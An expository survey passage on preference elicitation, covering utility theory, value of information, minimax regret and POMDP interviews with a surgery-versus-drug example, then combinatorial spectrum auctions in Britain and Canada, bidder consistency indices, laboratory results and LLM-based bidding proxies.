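# Preference elicitation in deployed settings: auctions, recommenders and clinical decisions

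## Deciding for someone whose preferences are only partly known

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they want, so that an adviser or a program can choose well on their behalf. Economists, physicians, decision analysts and computer scientists all do it, though they use different terms for it. A government selling radio licences has to find out what each telecoms company would pay for each combination of regions. A shop with thousands of cameras has to find out which ones a visitor would like, and a doctor advising on surgery has to find out how much the patient minds a particular complication. The person usually knows most of what the adviser needs to know, but asking takes time, and people get tired or confused. Much of the theory is therefore about which questions to ask and when to stop.

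The target of the questions is the person's utility function, a numerical scale of how much they value each possible outcome, such that they prefer the option with the higher expected value. To get the expected value (or expected utility) of an option d, multiply the utility u(s) of each outcome s by the probability that d leads to s, and add up:

EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a utility scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions. Roughly, the person can rank any two options; if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C; an outcome ranked between two others is as good to them as some gamble between those two; and adding the same chance of a third option to both sides of a comparison does not reverse their preference. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so analysts usually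 give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0.

Real preferences may not meet these conditions. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that a person cannot rank against one another, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Someone who has no ranking of blindness against paralysis will still answer a program's question about them, and the program will then store a number for a preference the person doesn't have.

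Suppose a patient can take a drug or have surgery. The drug is certain to lead to a state of health worth 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Surgery is equally likely to lead to full health or to a complication. The doctor knows only that the patient's utility for the complication, u, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Surgery then has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5u, which ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 and equals the drug's at u = 0.4. To advise the patient, the doctor needs to find out only whether u is above or below 0.4.

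### Why nobody asks for everything

When u is the only unknown, the doctor could keep asking until it was known to two decimals. This is not possible in larger problems. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes houses by 20 attributes, such as floor area, age and number of bedrooms, each with two to four possible values, which gives 47,775,744 possible houses. Its model of rental cars has 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars.

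Their remedy is to assume that the utility of a house is a sum of small pieces, each of which depends on one, two or three attributes. One piece might cover the pool, the yard and the fence together, because a buyer may want a pool only where there is a large fenced yard. That leaves 29 pieces and 160 unknown numbers. The assumption holds only if the buyer is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the values of each small group of attributes, however the groups combine. Even 160 numbers are too many, because if locating each one took five yes-or-no questions, the buyer would face 800 questions.

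In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) describe a method they built for advice on prenatal testing. They point out that hardly anyone will use a tool that requires an interview of several hours. They add that people need training to answer questions about utility at all, and that a significant share still give inconsistent answers afterwards.

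A decision rarely depends on the whole utility function. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives two reasons. Some outcomes cannot occur under any of the available options, so their utilities are irrelevant. Others can occur but affect the quality of the decision so little that learning their utilities is not worth the effort.

### Ratings, comparisons and gambles

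A query is a single question to the person. The easiest kind to write is a request to rate how good life with the complication would be, from 0 to 100. The answer is already a number, but it may not match the choices the person would make. A utility of u = 0.5 means that the patient would accept up to an even chance of death to be rid of the complication, and a patient who writes 50 has probably not considered that trade.

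A pairwise comparison asks which of two options the person prefers. Boutilier and colleagues remark that people typically find this easier than producing numbers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which concerns aligning AI systems with many people's values, uses only voters' preferences between two candidate responses, on the ground that asking for utilities is usually asking too much. However, a comparison doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. This is harmless when the system has a complete ranking, since it can choose the top option. With only a partial ranking, Boutilier and colleagues argue, the system cannot determine how far its choice might fall short of the best option, and so cannot determine whether it has asked enough questions.

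The standard gamble measures how strongly a person values an outcome by finding the lowest chance of the best result, with the worst result otherwise, that they would accept in exchange for it. Chajewska and colleagues give the usual medical wording, which asks people to imagine living with a condition and say whether they would take a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death. If the patient in the example refuses a pill with a 40 per cent chance of a cure, then u is above 0.4.

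Traditionally, the interviewer varies the chance until the answer changes, then records the chance at that point as the utility. This takes several questions for each outcome. The adaptive methods below ask about one gamble at a time, and each answer gives only a bound on the utility.

In the example, asking "drug or surgery?" would give exactly the same information as the gamble at 0.4 if the patient obeys expected utility. But real options often have many possible outcomes at different probabilities. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Benabbou and Perny consider plans in which later choices depend on earlier events. Because whole plans are too hard to compare, they ask people to compare one outcome at a time with a gamble between the best and the worst. These questions are somewhat artificial, since the patient has to imagine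 a pill that may kill them when no doctor is offering one.

### Putting probabilities on what the person wants

Utility uncertainty means treating the person's utility function as unknown and representing it by a probability distribution or a set of candidate functions. Chajewska and colleagues use a distribution, which they initially base on a database of other patients' utilities. They note that medical centres already hold such databases, gathered for cost-benefit studies. After each answer from the new patient, they update the distribution by Bayes' rule.

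Choosing under such a distribution is easy because expected utility is linear in the unknowns, so only their averages matter. Suppose every value of u between 0.2 and 0.8 is equally likely. The average is 0.5, which gives surgery an expected utility of 0.75. The drug's is 0.7, so the doctor recommends surgery.

The distribution also puts a price on questions. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer to a query. Write MEU(P) for the expected utility of the best option under the distribution P, and P_r for the distribution after answer r. Then

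VOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) · MEU(P_r) − MEU(P)

Suppose the doctor asks "is u above 0.4?" and the patient answers correctly. With probability two thirds the answer is yes, u now averages 0.6, and surgery is worth 0.8. With probability one third the answer is no, u averages 0.3, and surgery is worth 0.65, so the doctor switches to the drug, which is worth 0.7. The average over both answers is about 0.767, compared with 0.75 without asking, so the question is worth about 0.017.

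Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable threshold to ask about is always one where two strategies tie, so only a short list of thresholds needs checking instead of infinitely many. Asking the patient "is u above 0.5?" would split the range evenly, but it is worth only 0.0125, because a patient at 0.45 answers no and then gets the drug even though surgery suits them slightly better.

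Many newer systems score questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the person. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) proposes this measure, information gain, for choosing what to ask a new user, and *QUIVER* (2026) uses it for preference queries while also accounting for the cost of each action. For the patient, the even split at 0.5 yields a full bit of information, but the question at 0.4 leads to better treatment despite yielding only 0.92 of a bit. Although information gain is probably a good proxy for decision quality in most problems, it can lead a system to ask questions whose answers don't affect the decision.

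Now suppose one answer in five is wrong. The patient says "below" 40 per cent of the time, and a third of those answers come from people whose u is above 0.4. After "below", u therefore averages exactly 0.4, and the two options tie at 0.7. After "above", the doctor still recommends surgery. The doctor can't do better by switching after either answer, so the question's value falls from 0.017 to zero.

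### Guarding against the worst case

The alternative to a distribution is a bare set of utility functions that fit what the person has said so far. With no probabilities there are no averages to maximise, and one needs another rule. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option, for a given utility function. Its maximum regret is the largest such shortfall over the whole set U:

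MR(d, U) = max over u in U of [ max over d′ of EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u) ]

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. In the example, with u anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8:

| Option | Value if u = 0.2 | Value if u = 0.4 | Value if u = 0.8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Surgery | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Surgery wins again, this time with a guarantee: whatever the patient's true u, the advice costs them at most 0.1.

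Wang and Boutilier used the rule to guide questioning in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003). Each answer about a gamble raises the lower bound on a utility or reduces the upper bound. The system then recomputes maximum regret, and stops when it is low enough or when the expected improvement no longer justifies another question. In the patient's case, a question at 0.4 would reduce maximum regret to zero whatever the answer. A "no" at 0.5 would leave u between 0.2 and 0.5 and change the recommendation to the drug, with a possible shortfall of 0.05.

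Choosing which questions to ask is hard. Wang and Boutilier first ranked queries by their less helpful answer, but the process often stalled because every available query had one answer that improved nothing. Weighting the answers by their probabilities fixed this and worked best in their experiments, although it makes the method depend partly on probabilities again. Boutilier and colleagues tried always halving the widest remaining interval. This provably reduces regret, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With 160 unknowns, cutting the bound on regret to a sixteenth takes up to 640 queries. A strategy that focused on the utilities relevant to the current recommendation needed far fewer queries in simulation.

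People have criticised minimax regret for decades, mostly for being too cautious. It also breaks the principle, which many find compelling, that adding an option nobody would choose should not change the choice among the rest. Suppose we add a third treatment to the example, whose value to this patient could be anything from 0.4 to 0.85. Surgery's maximum regret rises to 0.25, because the new treatment might be worth 0.85 while surgery is worth only 0.6. The drug's maximum regret stays at 0.2, and the new treatment's is 0.5. The rule ranks the new treatment last, but adding it changes the recommendation from surgery to the drug.

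Boutilier and colleagues know the objections to the rule but defend it on practical grounds. It is hard to construct a believable probability distribution over the utility functions of a wide class of users, and computing with one requires approximations that reduce its theoretical advantages. Bounds are easier to obtain and maintain. They also report that companies using automated procurement systems to choose among suppliers have objected to probabilistic assurances and want to know the most they could be giving up. The rule is cautious, but a few well-chosen queries usually reduce the worst-case loss until it hardly matters.

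That last argument depends on correct answers, and the method is more fragile to mistakes than its guarantees suggest. Suppose the patient's u is 0.6 and they answer "below 0.4" by mistake. The set shrinks to values between 0.2 and 0.4, the computed regret of the drug is zero, and the patient loses 0.1 by taking it. Later questions won't reveal the mistake, because the strategies of Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. A distribution that includes an error rate for answers would still keep some probability on the true value.

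### The interview as a sequence of decisions

The value of information has so far been computed as if each question were the last, an approach Boutilier calls myopic. This can miss the value of asking more than one question. For the patient who errs one time in five, a single answer is worth nothing, but two answers with independent errors are worth 0.008.

Suppose the doctor asks once and the patient answers "below", which leaves surgery and the drug tied at 0.7. If the doctor asks again, the patient repeats "below" with probability 0.6, and the drug is then better, at 0.7 against 0.667 for surgery. With probability 0.4 the patient says "above", the two answers cancel, and surgery returns to 0.75. The average is 0.72, a gain of 0.02 over the tie, and the tie occurs 40 per cent of the time. A program that scores questions one at a time never reaches the second question, because it assigns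 no value to the first.

Boutilier's answer is to treat the whole interview as one problem. He uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of acting step by step while the true state of the world stays hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step the system either makes its decision, which ends the process, or asks a query q at a cost c(q). This elicitation cost stands for the time, effort, money or discomfort that answering imposes, as well as any computing time. The answer arrives with fixed probabilities of a false yes and a false no, and the system updates its distribution P. The value of standing at P is

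V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r) ] }

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. In words: take the best decision now, or pay for the best question and continue from wherever the answer leads. One formula settles both what to ask and when to stop. For the error-prone patient, the best plan is to stop after "above" and ask once more after "below". It takes 1.4 questions on average, so without discounting it pays as long as each question costs less than about 0.0057.

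In his own illustration, a user likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six, but the system does not know which two. The system can choose a safe seventh outcome, worth about 0.75, or a risky decision that leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chances. A correct answer to one question leaves at least two candidate pairs, and the best risky decision is then worth only about 0.725, so the myopic method asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome. Further answers could identify the pair and raise the value of the best risky decision to 0.95.

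The formula is hard to solve because the utility functions and the gambles both form continuous spaces, so Boutilier approximated V in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main computation took about 3.3 hours, after which choosing each question took hundredths of a second. In tests with simulated users, the program frequently looped or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was so loose. A year later, Wang and Boutilier went back to choosing one question at a time because looking ahead took so much computation.

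The penalties for asking questions in these experiments are also invented. Boutilier set the penalty per query at 0.08, 0.02 or 0.01 in different problems, on a scale where the worst and best outcomes differ by 1. The doctor should ask the patient the error-free question when the penalty is 0.01, but should ask nothing when it is 0.02. The formulation's central trade-off, between effort and decision quality, therefore depends on a number that somebody has to measure or make up.

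### What the models assume about people

All of this theory assumes that people have fixed preferences to find. In Boutilier's model, the utility function never changes during the interview. Boutilier and colleagues say that they leave out framing, where the wording of a question alters the answer, and the construction of preferences, where people work out what they want as they are asked. If one description of the complication puts the patient at 0.35 and another puts them at 0.45, the treatment depends on which description they were given. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) still assumes a unique true utility function, along with error-free answers.

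Models that do allow for error mostly treat it as response noise, variation in answers that does not come from a difference in what the person wants. Boutilier's model assumes that answers are wrong at a fixed rate. According to Chajewska and colleagues, however, people err most when the gamble is close to their point of indifference, and the utility an interviewer ends up with depends on the order in which the chances were offered. Repeating a question helps against independent errors, as with the 0.008 above, but not when the order of questions pushes a patient's answers the same way each time.

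Questions also have to take little enough time that a system can ask several. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) starts from the premise that time with real decision makers is costly, and reduces the number of questions by assuming in advance that more is better and that the person is averse to risk. These assumptions made elicitation significantly more efficient in its tests, but the second would misdescribe anyone who likes to gamble.

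The designer also chooses the list of attributes before the first question. The house model has 20 attributes. A buyer who cares about the smell of the stairwell or the distance to a sister's flat cannot say so, and the program leaves it out when computing regret. In the medical example, the patient may mind six weeks away from work more than the complication itself, and no gamble about u will reveal that.

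Finally, the person must have no reason to misreport. Boutilier raises this only in his closing remarks, where he imagines a user who conceals what they want because the system serves its owner's profit. A patient has little to gain by misleading their doctor about u, but a mobile operator bidding against rivals for spectrum may gain a great deal by misreporting.

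## Spectrum auctions in Britain and Canada: bidding on packages of licences

Mobile operators need licences to use radio frequencies, and some licences are worth much more together than apart. Suppose an operator would pay £30 million for the north of a country, £30 million for the south and £100 million for both. If the government sells the two licences separately, the operator has no safe way to bid. If it bids £30 million for each, it may lose a pair it values at £100 million. If it bids £50 million for each, it may win only one and overpay by £20 million. Economists call this the exposure problem. A combinatorial auction avoids it by letting participants bid on sets of items or otherwise express values that don't add up. The operator can offer £100 million for both licences as a package, which it wins as a whole or not at all.

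The government could put the packages together itself. The US Federal Communications Commission did this with a format, described in *Hierarchical Package Bidding* (Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues), that allows bids only on packages the regulator has defined. However, *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) points out that the seller's packages may not be the ones bidders want, and that different bidders may want different ones.

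Bidders who choose their own packages have far too many to go through. With k licences there are 2^k − 1 packages, which is 1,023 for ten licences and over a million for twenty. Canada's 2014 auction offered seven licences in each of 14 areas. Limits on how much a national operator could buy left it 18 choices per area, including buying nothing, so it had 18^14 possible packages, or about 3.75 × 10^17. Reading the list at one package a second would take about 12 billion years. If the values of the areas added up, the operator would need only 238 numbers, one for each of the 17 non-empty choices in each area. Boutilier and colleagues took this kind of shortcut with houses, but governments hold package auctions because the values often don't add up.

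### Simulated auctions with well-chosen questions

In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) tested whether an auctioneer could find the best allocation without hearing every value. Their simulated auctioneer asks one bidder at a time for the value of one package, and keeps a lower and an upper bound on each unknown value. They assume that a package is never worth less than a smaller one inside it, since a bidder can throw the extra licences away. An answer about one package therefore bounds the value of others. If the north and south licences are worth £100 million together, neither can be worth more than that alone. The auctioneer chooses its questions at random, but skips any package that the bounds have already ruled out for that bidder.

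With two bidders and ten items there are 2,046 values to ask about, and this method needed 361 on average. Hudson and Sandholm put the share at 17 per cent, and it kept falling as they added items. Picking at random among all the packages, including those already ruled out, saved almost no questions. An earlier, seemingly more sophisticated rule, which chose the package that appeared in the most remaining allocations, also did badly, needing either roughly half the values or all of them, depending on how it broke ties.

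The number of questions can grow even as their share of the total shrinks, because the total doubles with every added item. Even 180 questions per bidder is a lot for ten licences if each value is hard to work out. The tests used no human bidders. Hudson and Sandholm generated the values at random, because no real data were public, and every answer was exact.

They also proved that the auctioneer cannot stop without an upper bound on what each losing bidder would pay for everything on sale, because without that bound, giving the bidder all the items might be the best allocation. Their method allows a range of possible values for a package that a bidder has not been asked about, while the format that governments adopted assigns it a value of zero.

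### The clock auction and its missing bids

The simultaneous multi-round auction, in which bidders raise their offers on individual licences over many rounds, was the standard way to sell spectrum for almost 20 years from 1994. Regulators adopted the combinatorial clock auction to address the exposure problem. Trinidad used it in 2005 and Ofcom, the British regulator, in 2008. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues list sixteen countries that had used some version of it by 2017.

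The auction starts with a clock stage. The auctioneer announces a price for every licence, and each bidder names the one package it wants at those prices. If total demand for a licence exceeds supply, its price goes up in the next round. The stage ends when no licence has excess demand.

A clock round is a query that compares one package with all the others at once. Write v(x) for the value of package x to the bidder and p·x for its price. A bidder who always names the package with the largest gap between value and price is bidding straightforwardly, and from such a bidder the answer x means

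v(x) − p·x ≥ v(y) − p·y for every other package y

Even so, the clock stage can fail to reveal a value needed to find the best allocation. Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff (2015), in *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions*, give an example with two licences, A and B. The first bidder values A at 10. The second values B at 4 and the pair at 10. The third wants only the pair and also values it at 10. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 14. But as the two prices rise together, the second bidder gains more from the pair than from B alone, so it bids only for the pair and drops out when both prices reach 5. It never reveals that it values B at 4, and the clock stage ends with a total value of 10, even though every bidder has answered honestly.

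In the second stage, called the supplementary round, bidders can supply such values by submitting sealed bids on further packages and raising their earlier bids. A computer then searches the bids from both stages for the combination with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. Each winner pays roughly the least that would still have beaten the other bidders' offers for the same licences, which is usually less than it bid. This rule is meant to make honest bidding safe, since a higher bid improves the chance of winning without directly raising the price.

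If a bidder values a package but never bids on it, which is called a missing bid, the computer counts the package as worthless to that bidder. For example, if the operator in the first example bids £100 million for north and south together and submits nothing else, it cannot win the north alone, even if nobody else wants it.

Missing bids also lower the prices that other bidders pay. Kroemer and colleagues describe two bidders who each offer 5 for one of two identical licences. Each can win a licence without displacing the other, so neither pays anything. If the second bidder also offers 9 for both licences, the first pays 4, because its presence reduces the second bidder's accepted offer from 9 to 5.

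### What the activity rules do to an inconsistent bidder

Activity rules discourage bidders from sitting out the clock stage, watching their rivals and making their real bids at the end. In Canada's 2014 version, each licence carries points, and a bidder's allowance of points can only fall as the rounds go on. A bidder may exceed its allowance only if the larger package has become cheaper relative to the packages it chose when it gave up points. This is a revealed-preference rule, which requires bids to be consistent with the values implied by the bidder's earlier choices.

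The same reasoning limits supplementary bids. If a bidder chose package x in the final clock round at prices p, its bid b on any other package y must satisfy

b(y) ≤ b(x) + p·y − p·x

The bidder's bid for y may exceed its bid for x by no more than the difference between the two packages' final clock prices. Earlier rounds further limit bids for packages that exceed the bidder's final allowance of points. The bid for x has no upper limit.

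Here is a small case of inconsistency, again from Kroemer and colleagues. A bidder chooses between two licences:

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | A |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | B |

The first choice implies that B is worth at most 40 more than A, and the second that it is worth at least 50 more, so no fixed pair of values fits both. The bidder switched to B after B became more expensive relative to A, which the points rule allows as long as B carries no more points than A. The bidder may have made a mistake, but a larger budget in the second round would also explain the switch.

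Clock-round choices that don't match a bidder's true values can restrict its later bids. Suppose a bidder values A at 100 and B at 160. At the final clock prices of 30 and 80, B is the better buy, but the bidder chooses A because its board has not yet approved spending 80. In the supplementary round, it may now bid at most 50 more for B than for A. If it bids its true value of 100 for A, it can bid only 150 for B, 10 less than B is worth to it. It could bid the full 160 for B by raising its bid for A to 110, but it would then risk winning A for more than A is worth to it.

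Kroemer and colleagues measured inconsistency with an index that the economist Sydney Afriat devised. Multiplying the price of each chosen package by a factor e between 0 and 1 weakens what each choice implies, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the table above, the first choice then implies only that B is worth at most 50 − 10e more than A, and the second that it is worth at least 80e − 30 more. These are compatible when e is no more than 80/90, so the index is 0.89. One can read this as the bidder wasting up to 11 per cent of its spending on inconsistent choices. A score of 1 means some set of values would explain all the bids, though these need not be the bidder's real values.

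### Britain in 2013

In early 2013 Ofcom sold 28 licences in two frequency bands, 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz, and then published the bids. Large bidders could choose among about 750 packages. Over 52 clock rounds, the seven bidders named 7.7 different packages each on average. They then made 39.6 supplementary bids each, of which 31.9 were on packages they had not named before. Kroemer and colleagues computed the consistency scores:

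| Bidder | Supplementary bids | Index, clock bids only | Index, all bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | 94 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Niche | 89 | 0.995 | 0.814 |
| Everything Everywhere | 48 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Hutchison 3G | 17 | 0.988 | 0.845 |
| Telefónica | 11 | 1 | 0.467 |
| HKT | 9 | 1 | 0.626 |
| MLL | 9 | 1 | 0.619 |

Vodafone made the most bids, covering about an eighth of the packages it could bid on, and Telefónica covered 1.5 per cent. Most clock bids were close to consistent, with a median score of 0.995, but the median fell to 0.811 when Kroemer and colleagues included the supplementary bids.

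This fall could have happened even if bidders weren't confused. In the clock stage a bidder picks the best package at given prices, while in the supplementary round it should state what each package is worth. A bidder that repeats its clock prices in the supplementary round can fail the test, because those prices may be well below the packages' values, and further below for some packages than for others. Telefónica's score of 0.467 could come from this kind of cautious bidding.

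Many supplementary bids were close to the activity rule's limit. The median bid was 92.3 per cent of its limit, and for Vodafone and Telefónica the medians were 98.1 and 96.5 per cent. Kroemer and colleagues infer that bidders would have offered more if their clock bids had not restricted them. Bidders can also bid up to the limit to raise their rivals' prices, but the researchers saw little sign of that in Britain.

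The auction raised £2.23 billion, while the winning bids added up to £5.25 billion. Revenue was below expectations, and the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, investigated. To study the effect of missing bids, Kroemer and colleagues estimated the bidders' values and simulated the sale with straightforward bidders. When each bidder added ten packages in the second stage, the auction still achieved 96.1 per cent of the highest possible total value. But revenue was only 33.3 per cent of that total, compared with 62.9 per cent when everyone bid on everything. If the estimates are roughly right, the missing bids reduced revenue for taxpayers much more than they reduced the total value of the allocation.

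### Canada in 2014

In Canada's 700 MHz auction, Bell and Telus each made about 545 supplementary bids and Rogers made about a dozen, out of 3.75 × 10^17 packages open to each of them. Bidding on every package was impossible in practice, and the rules also prevented it. *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017) notes that each bidder could submit only several hundred packages, and that bidders generally stopped short of the limit.

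Rogers made only a dozen bids but accounted for 62 per cent of the revenue. It had wanted much the same thing throughout, an A licence and one licence from the B and C blocks, so it perhaps had few other preferences to report. Bell and Telus had to divide the remaining B and C licences between them area by area, and Kroemer and colleagues think this explains much of their bidding. A small number of bids therefore does not by itself show that bidders left important preferences unreported.

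The consistency scores for Canada are less certain than those for Britain, because the regulator published the bids but not the clock prices. Kroemer and colleagues reconstructed the prices from the bids, and found scores of a similar size under the different price paths that fitted. The 2017 calculation gives higher scores for most bidders:

| Bidder | Clock bids, 2015 estimate | Clock bids, 2017 calculation | All bids, 2015 estimate | All bids, 2017 calculation |
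|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0.871 | 0.930 | 0.159 | 0.417 |
| Telus | 0.930 | 0.970 | 0.235 | 0.488 |
| Rogers | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.454 | 0.742 |
| Videotron | 0.728 | 0.879 | 0.493 | 0.560 |
| SaskTel | 0.499 | 1 | 0.384 | 1 |

The two calculations differ so much that SaskTel is one of the least consistent bidders in one and perfectly consistent in the other. This may be partly because Kroemer and colleagues use a stricter version of Afriat's index, which, unlike the standard version, does not let a bidder's budget change between rounds. In both calculations, Rogers was the most consistent of the three national operators and Bell the least, and scores fell sharply once the supplementary bids were included. I would not rely on any individual Canadian figure beyond that.

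### Laboratory auctions with known values

Nobody outside the companies knows what the British and Canadian licences were worth to them. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values and can compare the bids with them. Kroemer and colleagues reanalysed 16 laboratory auctions, each with four bidders, 24 blocks of spectrum and up to 2,400 packages per bidder. The bidders made an average of 8.3 supplementary bids each. Efficiency, the winners' total value as a share of the highest possible, was 89.3 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent in the older simultaneous auction, which allowed bids on single licences only.

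One reason the less expressive format did better is that bids on single licences can be added together, which gives the auctioneer at least a rough estimate of a bidder's value for every combination. In the clock auction, the estimate for a package without a bid is zero.

These auctions also show that consistency scores can overstate how well bids reflect bidders' true values. The median score for the clock bids alone was a perfect 1, meaning that the choices fitted some set of values. It fell to 0.816 when Kroemer and colleagues tested the same bids against the subjects' true values. The activity rule then stopped subjects from bidding as much as the package was worth to them in 57.2 per cent of the supplementary bids.

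To separate this problem from missing bids, Kroemer and colleagues replaced the subjects with programs in the second stage. The programs bid the true values, or as close to them as the rule allowed, on a chosen number of extra packages. The table gives the resulting efficiency:

| Extra packages per bidder | After straightforward clock bids | After the subjects' real clock bids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 86.3% |
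| 10 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| All | 100% | 95.0% |

The clock stage caused a loss of about 5 percentage points that even a bid on every package could not recover. Missing bids therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, compared three package auction formats in the laboratory, including a single-stage clock auction. In all three, the main source of inefficiency was the bidders' choice of packages, not their strategies or the auction rules. Most bidders picked a few packages early and kept to them.

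*Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, 2010) also found that experimental subjects bid on few packages, even when software calculated the profits for them. The software listed every package and could sort the list by current profit. In rounds 11 to 15 of the six-item auctions, bidders who could use all six items still bid on an average of only 2.0 of the 13.3 packages that would have earned them a profit, usually including the most profitable one.

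This may do no harm. Kagel and colleagues proved that an auction that picks the highest total of bids reaches the best allocation if bidders bid high enough on the packages they would receive in it, even if they bid on no others. In the cases they classified as easy, bidding for the most profitable package led to that allocation. In the hard cases, as with the bidder who never mentioned B, prices led bidders away from the relevant package, and efficiency was significantly lower.

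### Did bidders find it too hard, or did they have other reasons?

Cognitive limits could naturally explain these results. In the laboratory the values were fixed, and no subject had a board to satisfy or a rival to face in the market afterwards. Freight carriers also submit few package bids. But strategy may have played some part even in the laboratory. Kagel and colleagues suggest that a bidder who was provisionally winning might have held off bidding further in the hope of a low price. Their rounds also lasted only 15 to 25 seconds, while a telecoms company can prepare for months.

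The Austrian auction of 2013 is the best evidence that operators can submit many bids when they have a reason to. According to the regulator, three bidders made about 4,000 supplementary bids in total, mostly on very large packages. Each could have bid on 12,810 packages. They may have wanted to raise their rivals' prices. In the example with two identical licences, the bidder that adds an offer of 9 for both makes its rival pay 4 and still pays nothing itself. Bidders had seen the risk of not doing this in Switzerland in 2012, where one operator paid almost 482 million francs and another about 360 million for nearly the same licences. The Austrian auctioneer received many more bids than the British one, but if that was their motive, it may have learned less from each bid about what the bidders wanted.

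Strategic bidding can also distort the clock stage. Some small Canadian operators bid on licences outside their own areas. Kroemer and colleagues suspect they did this to preserve their points while keeping prices low at home.

Some bids also look more like spending ceilings than estimates of what a package was worth. Bell's highest bid in 2014 was CA$1,000 short of CA$4 billion, and Telus's was exactly CA$3.75 billion, although these figures alone don't prove that the companies were bidding to a budget. Bell paid CA$566 million in the end, so a company that limited its bids to what it could afford might have held back unnecessarily.

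Bidders may also change their valuations during the auction. An operator that sees strong demand for a frequency band may conclude that the band is worth more than its analysts thought. Its later bids will then be inconsistent with its earlier ones, and a test that assumes fixed values will misclassify this learning as error.

The laboratory studies provide good evidence that people consider too few packages even when nothing prevents them from considering more. The published bids from Britain and Canada are consistent with that explanation, but also with the other explanations. A bidder that did not bid on a package may have had no use for it, not thought of it, been unable to afford it or preferred to hide its interest.

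### Newer formats, and interviews by language models

Kroemer and colleagues doubt the obvious remedy, a stricter activity rule that checks each clock bid against the bidder's whole history. With dozens of licences, people would probably need software to bid consistently at all, and the rule would penalise bidders who had learned something during the auction. For its 2015 auction, Canada tried to make bids more expressive by allowing a restricted form of supplementary bids that can be added together, so one bid can supply values for many combinations.

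Other regulators changed the stages themselves. In 2016 Denmark introduced a version in which bidders can bid on several packages in every clock round, winners pay what they bid, and there is no supplementary round. Denmark used it again in 2019, and Norway used it in 2020.

Canada's 2023 sale of 3800 MHz licences had no supplementary round for packages either. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock stage in which bidders stated how many interchangeable blocks they wanted in each area, followed by a stage that assigned specific frequencies. The auction took 98 rounds and awarded 4,099 licences to 20 bidders. In the paper's simulation of the sale, each bidder always chose the most profitable of the packages its real counterpart had bid on. The simulation came close to the real allocation and underestimated revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. This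 suggests that straightforward bidding describes that auction fairly well, though the researchers had estimated bidders' values from the same bids, after smoothing out some of the back-and-forth in the bidding.

Another proposal keeps the packages but changes how the auctioneer asks about them. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each bidder a proxy, a program built on a large language model that interviews the bidder and submits bids for them. The most successful version first asks in ordinary language what the bidder wants. It then asks for the values of particular packages, or whether the bidder is content with a package at given prices. It also uses the conversation to estimate values for packages that never came up, which the clock auction would value at zero, and reduces these estimates by a quarter to avoid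 overbidding.

In auctions of six items among three bidders, this proxy reached 75 per cent efficiency after two interactions per bidder. A similar proxy without the opening question needed four, and a conventional query method needed ten. The proxy's advantage was in quickly getting a rough picture of bidders' values. A hybrid that started with the language model and switched to the conventional method took about ten more interactions than the conventional method alone to learn a bidder's values exactly.

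The bidders were also language models. Huang and colleagues had a model write a description of each simulated person, including dollar values for some packages and a procedure for valuing the rest. They fixed a complete and consistent set of values for that person before the questions began. GPT-4o mini played both the bidder and the proxy, and the bidders never lied. This made them easier to question than an operator's bidding team, which might contradict itself, revise its view halfway through or decline to tell a program what it would really pay. Huang and colleagues leave strategic answers, larger auctions and experiments with human bidders to future work.

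## Procurement and freight auctions: what buyers and suppliers were willing to express

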